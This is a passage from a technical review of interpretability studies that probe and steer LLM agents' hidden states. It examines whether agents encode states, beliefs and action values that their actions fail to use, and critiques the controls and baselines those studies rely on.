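Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the program's properties up to 50 steps later. For Laguna, the AUC for predicting whether the program would pass all tests fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 on SWE-Bench-Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-Bench-Pro, as the prediction distance grew to 25 steps. At longer distances, it levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60 respectively. The researchers conclude that the agent represents programs it has not yet written, up to roughly 25 steps ahead.

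With so few edits, the program often stays the same between the current step and the later one. If a run has two edits at random points in 52 steps, a ten-step window contains neither edit 65% of the time, and a 25-step window contains neither 27% of the time. An edit may also leave the test result unchanged. A probe that decodes only the present state would therefore predict later results fairly well, and its accuracy would decline gradually with distance, like the accuracy observed here.

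Task difficulty could explain the part of the probe's performance that doesn't decline with distance. The program for an easy task is likely to be correct both 25 and 50 steps ahead. Holding out whole tasks keeps the probe from memorising them, but it can still learn to recognise easy tasks. The researchers collected up to ten runs of each task, so they could check whether the probe separates successful from failed runs of the same task. They could also test only the cases where the property changes, which would show whether the hidden states predict an edit.

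### Success after one move

Task difficulty is even more likely to explain the results of *From Actions to Understanding*, in which Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise successful and failing steps. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two text environments, ScienceWorld (science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores). They let the agent continue from each step several times and averaged the final rewards.

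A step was labelled a success if its average was typical of known successes and unusual for known failures, and a failure in the opposite case. This method, conformal prediction, keeps the expected rate of each kind of labelling error below 10%. It leaves ambiguous steps unlabelled, which makes the probe's classification task easier.

Linear probes were right 83–100% of the time on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld tasks, depending on the step and layer. They were right 50–100% of the time on unfamiliar kinds and 60–95% of the time in ALFWorld. Kaur and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent has an internal notion of success at each step.

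But the probes did best when the agent had made almost no progress. In ScienceWorld, the agent always starts by replying "OK" to the instructions, so by step 2 it has made at most one real move. The probes were already 100% accurate by then, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, they were 95% accurate at step 2 and less accurate at every later step. Some tasks are easier for this agent than others, and the instructions identify the task. The right baseline would be a classifier that reads only the instructions.

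The test sets also seem to have been very small. All the ALFWorld accuracies are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 examples, and many of the ScienceWorld figures are consistent with about a dozen examples. With 20 examples, a measured accuracy of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 50% to 90%.

The researchers also tried to steer the agent by adding the difference between hidden states from successful and failing runs at step 3. This raised its accuracy in ScienceWorld by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% for sampling several attempts and keeping the best, and 6.8% for further training on preferred and rejected trajectories. Over all 525 test tasks, a gain of 1.1 percentage points would be about six extra successes, too few to establish that this difference represents success.

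## When the state is encoded but the action ignores it

An agent that walks into a wall may have misjudged where the wall is, or it may have located the wall correctly and moved anyway. Okcu and colleagues found three moves that look like the second kind in their grid world with a key and a door. When they showed gpt-oss-20b the same grid again and asked whether the chosen direction was blocked, it correctly answered yes. Three cases show only that this can happen, so to measure the problem across many decisions, the researchers compared each move with the one implied by the agent's decoded belief and inferred preferences.

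### Regret and its two parts

Suppose an agent stands next to a door and is 80% sure that it has the key. RIGHT leads through the door and LEFT leads away from it. The table gives invented values for the situation after each move.

| | RIGHT | LEFT |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has the key | 10 | 5 |
| Agent has no key | 0 | 5 |

The regret of a move is the value of the best move minus the value of the chosen one. LEFT has a regret of 5 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected regret is 0.8 × 5 = 4. This total has two parts:

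- Given the agent's belief, RIGHT is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and LEFT is worth 5. Choosing LEFT gives up 3, which the agent could have avoided without learning anything new. This is the belief-action gap, R.
- An agent that could first check whether it had the key would get 10 or 5, which averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. That is 1 more than the best single move can offer. This is the value of knowing the state, I.

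In general, let q be the belief, a the chosen move and Q(s, a) the value of the state that a leads to from s. Then

R = max_b E_q[Q(s, b)] − E_q[Q(s, a)],

I = E_q[max_b Q(s, b)] − max_b E_q[Q(s, b)],

and R + I is the expected regret.

Okcu and colleagues took the belief from probes for position, key and door. For the values they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from choices. Each state gets a value g, a weighted sum of the components of its average hidden state, and fitting adjusts the weights to make the agent's actual moves likely under

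P(a | s) ∝ exp(g(state after a)).

They fitted one set of values to the moves the model made when forced to answer immediately, and another to the moves it made after reasoning.

### A smaller gap and a blurrier belief

The data cover 3,194 decisions. The decoding scores in the table are for states missing from the probes' training data.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Key decoded correctly | 100% | 89.5% |
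| Door decoded correctly | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position decoded | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings the action closer to what the belief recommends, even though the belief itself becomes less precise.

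But a less certain decoded belief can shrink the gap alone. Suppose the agent at the door still goes LEFT, but its decoded belief is 50:50. Both moves are worth 5, so the gap drops from 3 to 0. The value of knowing the state rises from 1 to 2.5, and the expected regret falls from 4 to 2.5. Each number moves in the same direction as it did in the experiment, although the agent has made the same choice with the same values. The researchers know the true state at every step, so they could rule this out by calculating regret from the true state instead of the decoded belief.

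The inferred values are also unreliable. On new states, they predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. If the inferred values don't match the agent's real preferences, a move that suits those preferences will count as a gap.

In a related experiment with four rooms, using optimal moves instead of the agent's own as the training target raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. The researchers infer that the hidden states contain a cleaner ranking of moves than the one the agent acts on. I would want to see a control with random vectors before accepting that inference.

 

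Such grids have few states (142 in the main one), while each state's vector has thousands of components, so the weights can give each state almost any value. The test leaves out decisions from certain states, but the cells around those states also border other cells, and training on decisions from those other cells has already shaped most of the values the test needs. A separate random vector for each state might therefore do nearly as well.

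### Changing the text and changing the activations

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to answer. Across 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the model's final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, after an average of six changes.

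For 46 of these decisions, they also asked six questions after each sentence: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, and in only 14 of those cases an answer became right or wrong at the same point. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. In those 66 cases, the decision seems to have gone wrong while the agent's knowledge stayed intact, but the questions didn't cover where the key and the goal were, so an agent could answer all six correctly and still be mistaken about which way to go.

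Editing the reasoning text strongly affected which move the model preferred. Given the prompt for one decision and the reasoning from another, the model assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the transplanted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the original decision. Adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second choice switched its preference in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. The transplanted reasoning also describes the agent's situation in the other decision, so the model may have been acting on the state in the text instead of the one in the grid.

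Editing activations did much less. The researchers changed the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens, one layer at a time:

- Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as a random direction of the same size.
- Replacing a low-dimensional part of the hidden states with the same part from another run never produced the intended move.
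- Replacing the whole window produced it in 20.8% of pairs, at the best layer.

They chose this window because a probe could read from it how settled the model's decision was, not because it encoded the agent's position or the key. So these edits don't test whether the agent uses its belief about the state.

### Reading off the better action

Luo and colleagues looked for the value of each available action, which is closer to the decision. They studied gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen2.5 models in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and in a 5×5 grid where the agent sees only the neighbouring cells and the prompt lists everything seen so far. The agents often fell into loops. On the grid, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 12.6% of runs and repeated a back-and-forth pattern in 81%.

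In the grid, an action's value is minus the number of steps that would remain after it if all unknown cells were open. A linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the last token of the prompt. In WebShop, the value of clicking a product is the average final reward over 40 sampled continuations. Another linear probe compared the hidden states at two product codes and predicted which product had the higher value.

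The researchers call it value-policy dissociation when the probe picks the better action and the agent doesn't. The table shows the percentage of tested states in which this happened.

| Environment and model | Both right | Only agent right | Only probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 1.8 | 58.3 | 0.3 |
| Grid, gpt-oss-20b | 62.2 | 0.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 0.2 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
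| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 8.3 | 43.9 | 7.4 |
| WebShop, gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 12.7 | 39.8 | 5.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 9.5 | 39.8 | 10.3 |

The grid probes are right about 98% of the time or more, so nearly all of the agent's errors must fall in the third column. That concentration gives no information beyond the two accuracies. In WebShop, however, gpt-oss-20b chose the better product 52% of the time when the probe was right and 72% of the time when it was wrong. An agent that relied on the decoded value should do better when the probe is right.

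It is less clear whether the probes read a value that the model has computed. In an open grid, each move can be scored by how far the goal lies in that direction. If the goal is three columns to the right and one row up, RIGHT scores 3, UP 1, LEFT −3 and DOWN −1. The highest-scoring move is always on a shortest route, and the scores are just differences between coordinates. A linear probe could therefore find the best move from the coordinates even if the model had never compared any moves.

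Detours are better evidence because the coordinates alone are misleading there. A further linear readout recovered the remaining distance from every cell of the grid. Where known obstacles forced a detour, it was far more accurate than counting rows and columns, so the hidden states contain more than the two positions. In WebShop, the probe might rely on simpler cues, such as a product's place in the search results. The researchers compared it with a baseline that matches words in the product description to the request, but this comparison doesn't rule out such cues.

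### A direction that reads and a direction that steers

A probe can read a value perfectly along a direction that has no effect on the action. Suppose a hidden state has two components,

h₁ = v + n and h₂ = n,

where v is how much better RIGHT is than LEFT, and n is an unrelated habit of going right (or left, if n is negative). A probe can recover v exactly as h₁ − h₂. But suppose the later layers choose RIGHT only if h₁ + h₂, which equals v + 2n, is positive. With v = 1 and n = −1, the hidden state is (0, −1). The probe correctly reads 1 in favour of RIGHT, while the later layers get −1 and choose LEFT.

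The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 2 adds (1, −1) to the hidden state. This edit leaves h₁ + h₂ at −1, so the agent still goes left. Adding (2, 0) raises the reading by the same amount, but h₁ + h₂ becomes 1 and the agent goes right. The second edit matches how the hidden state would change if v itself rose by 2. The probe's direction is different because the probe also has to cancel out the habit.

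Luo and colleagues estimate the second kind of direction from pairs of examples, a method they call Natural Value Transport. For each pair, Δv is the difference in value and Δh the difference in activations. They fit a matrix B that minimises

Σ wᵢ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²,

where wᵢ is the weight of each pair and the last term keeps B small. To steer the model, they multiply B by the change in value that they want and add the result to the hidden states.

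In the later layers, these edits shifted the models' preferences towards the better action more consistently than edits along the probe's direction did. Neither random directions of the same size nor shuffled versions of the method reproduced this pattern. The size of the edits partly explains why the probe's direction did worse. Edits calibrated to the probe's reading had little effect, but edits along the same direction worked at some layers when scaled to the size of the other edits.

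The grid version may be steering by whether a move is blocked rather than by the move's value. Its pairs are prompts that differ only in whether a newly observed cell is blocked. The agent sees only neighbouring cells, so blocking that cell always blocks one of its four moves. B could therefore have picked up "UP is blocked" instead of "UP is worth less". Pairs with obstacles further away would distinguish these possibilities, since those obstacles change the values but leave all four moves open.

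Luo and colleagues then let the probe choose the preferred action and used B to push the agent towards it throughout each task.

| Environment and model | Tasks | Measure | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | success rate | 0.140 | 0.300 |
| Grid, gpt-oss-20b | 100 | success rate | 0.580 | 0.640 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | success rate | 0.590 | 0.680 |
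| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | mean reward | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, gpt-oss-20b | 503 | mean reward | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | mean reward | 0.358 | 0.452 |

The WebShop results cover only tasks in which the agent had to choose between several products, so the baselines differ from the models' averages over all 1,502 tasks (0.509, 0.250 and 0.293). All six results improved, but a gain of six maps out of 100 could be chance. The grid gains are also small given the probe's accuracy. An agent that followed a probe with 98% accuracy should reach the goal on most maps, but the steered Qwen2.5-7B reached it on 30%.

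### Beliefs about an opponent

An agent playing against another player has to infer something the prompt doesn't state. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tests how well models turn observations into a belief and the belief into an action. It covers three games and three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. The most detailed results come from a repeated game with two actions, A and B. The prompt gives the payoffs and the history, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to estimate.

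Linear probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons across the games. But the decoded beliefs were fragile. When the model had to work out which of two types of opponent it faced, probes on the larger models were over 75% accurate if the types differed only in how often they played A, but less than 65% accurate if each type also changed its strategy between two kinds of round. The beliefs also became less responsive to evidence over time. By round 10, the correlation between changes in the decoded belief and the changes required by Bayes' rule was less than half its initial value.

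For the second step, the researchers calculated the best response to each decoded belief. This response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal payoffs, and the best response to its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

These figures don't only measure failures to use beliefs, because in many of the games the best action doesn't depend on what the model believes about its opponent. The payoffs were random, so in half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the study's sample prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so a model that plays A has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about its opponent. A player who ignored the history and assumed that the opponent was equally likely to play A or B would pick the best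 action in more than three quarters of games.

The 95% includes tiny losses because the comparison uses the model's full probabilities. A model that gave the right action a probability of 0.99 would still earn slightly less than the best response. The general conclusion still held when the researchers counted only the model's most likely action. Part of the problem was that Llama preferred the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but was much less reliable when the best response was B. It still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

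In the repeated game, steering along the probe's direction moved the models' play closer to what would suit the new belief in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In a simplified form of poker, the rate for gpt-oss-20b was about 50%. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' play considerably but didn't consistently raise their payoffs, so even with the belief in plain text, these models often failed to work out the best response.

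More recent models do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the best response to its own stated belief would have earned more than the action it chose in only 8.5% of two-action games. The share rose to 28.1% in games with three actions.

### Right answers, wrong moves

Researchers can also find the gap without looking at hidden states. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems that pick an agent's next action from a list without writing any reasoning, and compared them with GPT-6.1, a reasoning model. They used 19,663 situations from simulated households, text games, customer service and other settings. For each situation, they asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as what the agent was holding and whether its last action had worked.

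The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 83% to 94% of situations. These situations accounted for 73% to 85% of their wrong actions. If factual accuracy had no bearing on the choice of action, the two percentages would be equal for each system. The second was lower for all six, so correct answers were associated with better actions.

Even when these systems had all the facts right, their choices were marked wrong in 10% to 21% of situations. But in the household tasks, an exact search showed that 34% of GPT-6.1's supposed errors of this kind were also optimal choices.

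#### Enough facts to settle the action

A system may also answer every question correctly and lack a fact that nobody asked about. Li and colleagues give a condition for ruling this out. Let G(s) be the set of correct actions in situation s. For every group S of situations with the same factual answers, there must be at least one action that is correct in all of them:

⋂_{s ∈ S} G(s) ≠ ∅.

In the small grid with the key and the door, "the agent has the key" and "the door is shut" would not meet this condition, because the route to the door depends on where the agent stands. Adding the agent's position would meet it.

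The researchers generated 1,200 situations that meet the condition. Each has a list of four rules, and the system must follow the first rule that applies, or take a default action if none does. JEV, a commercial system from TypeSafe AI, answered the questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly. The table shows how often it then chose the right action.

| What JEV received | Correct actions |
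|---|---|
| History only | 79.1% |
| History and irrelevant facts | 75.1% |
| History and its own earlier answers | 96.8% |
| Facts only | 100% |

A short program that applied the rules to JEV's answers got 99.6% right. JEV could find the facts and apply the rules, but often failed when it had to do both at once. In about half of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one. In most of the others, it responded to a true but irrelevant fact.

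Not every system has this problem. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the history alone. GPT-6.1 scored 92.8%, but it had misread at least one relevant fact in 60 of its 86 errors, so most of its failures came from misreading the state rather than ignoring it.

#### Household tasks

In the household tasks, JEV mostly needed help identifying the next subgoal. It chose the correct action in 71.6% of 644 situations. Giving it a correct list of the facts a planner would need raised its accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while naming the next subgoal, such as fetching a particular object, raised it by 16.3. On its own, JEV identified the subgoal in only 66.8% of situations. Still, in 37% of its errors, it gave the right facts and the right subgoal when asked separately but chose an action that didn't fit them. GPT-6.1 chose the correct action 95.3% of the time without help, and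 no added information improved this by more than 2.5 points.

The mismatch was more pronounced in customer service. The researchers edited one field of a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. JEV and three other strong systems answered every question about the edited records correctly but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases.

### Did the model know?

A probe may compute something that the model never computed, as the non-linear probes for disc colour did in Othello, so a successful probe does not by itself show that an agent knows something and fails to act on it. In WebShop, the hidden states could contain a product's price and how well its title matches the request. A probe trained on rewards would learn to combine the two, and its output would look like a value that the model had computed and then ignored.

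As a control for Llama, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* trained the same kind of probe directly on the facts in the prompt. For the opponent's type, this baseline stayed near chance while the probe on hidden states did better, so the network had computed some of that information. For the opponent's strategy, which is the belief behind the 95% figure, the baseline did nearly as well as the probe on hidden states. A probe could estimate this strategy by counting the opponent's past moves. An untrained network is another useful baseline, as in the Othello experiments, but neither Okcu and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report one.

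Minimum description length measures how much a probe has to learn by counting the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The sender trains the probe only on labels already sent, so a probe that needs many examples makes the message longer. For the simplest version of the opponent's type, the hidden states shortened the message by a factor of up to 1.85 for Llama and 1.20 for gpt-oss-20b. This shows that the information is fairly easy to extract, but a probe could also easily learn a simple combination of features that the model never uses.

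A probe can also be trained to predict the model's stated belief instead of the true answer. In the repeated game, the stated belief was easier to decode just before the action than the true answer. The stated-belief labels include the model's mistakes, so they tie the decoded information more closely to the model.

The claim that a model does not act on a state it encodes can also be wrong, because an edit that changes nothing may have missed the part of the representation that the model uses. If Luo and colleagues had tried only the calibrated probe direction, they might have concluded that the models do not use value, but other edits at the same layers changed the models' preferences.

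Several controls can help narrow down why an edit rarely changes the action. One is a positive control, an edit at the same location that is already known to change the action. Okcu and colleagues had none for gpt-oss-20b. Swapping the entire hidden state gives a rough idea of how much influence a location has. In their experiment, this swap worked in 20.8% of pairs, so the steering direction's 3.6% looks less surprising than it would if the swap had worked in every pair. The model could still attend to the reasoning text before the edited window. Blocking attention to that text, or editing every layer, would show whether the model had recovered the original information from it.

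The most direct control is to ask the edited model about the state. Suppose researchers change the hidden states that encode whether the agent has the key, then ask the model whether the agent has it. If the answer changes but the move does not, the edit changed the encoded information, and the move doesn't depend on that information in the way the answer does. If neither changes, the edit probably didn't change that information. None of the three studies that edited hidden states reports this test.

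Li and colleagues' factual questions need neither a probe nor an edit, but the system answers each one separately from choosing its action, so a question may lead it to work out a fact that it had not already worked out. In a small comparison by Okcu and colleagues, for all 15 states tested, gpt-oss-20b correctly reported whether each neighbouring cell was blocked. Probes on its hidden states from the original decisions, before reasoning, were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The probes may have been too weak, but it is also possible that, in the three moves into a wall, the model did not work out that the way was blocked until it was asked.
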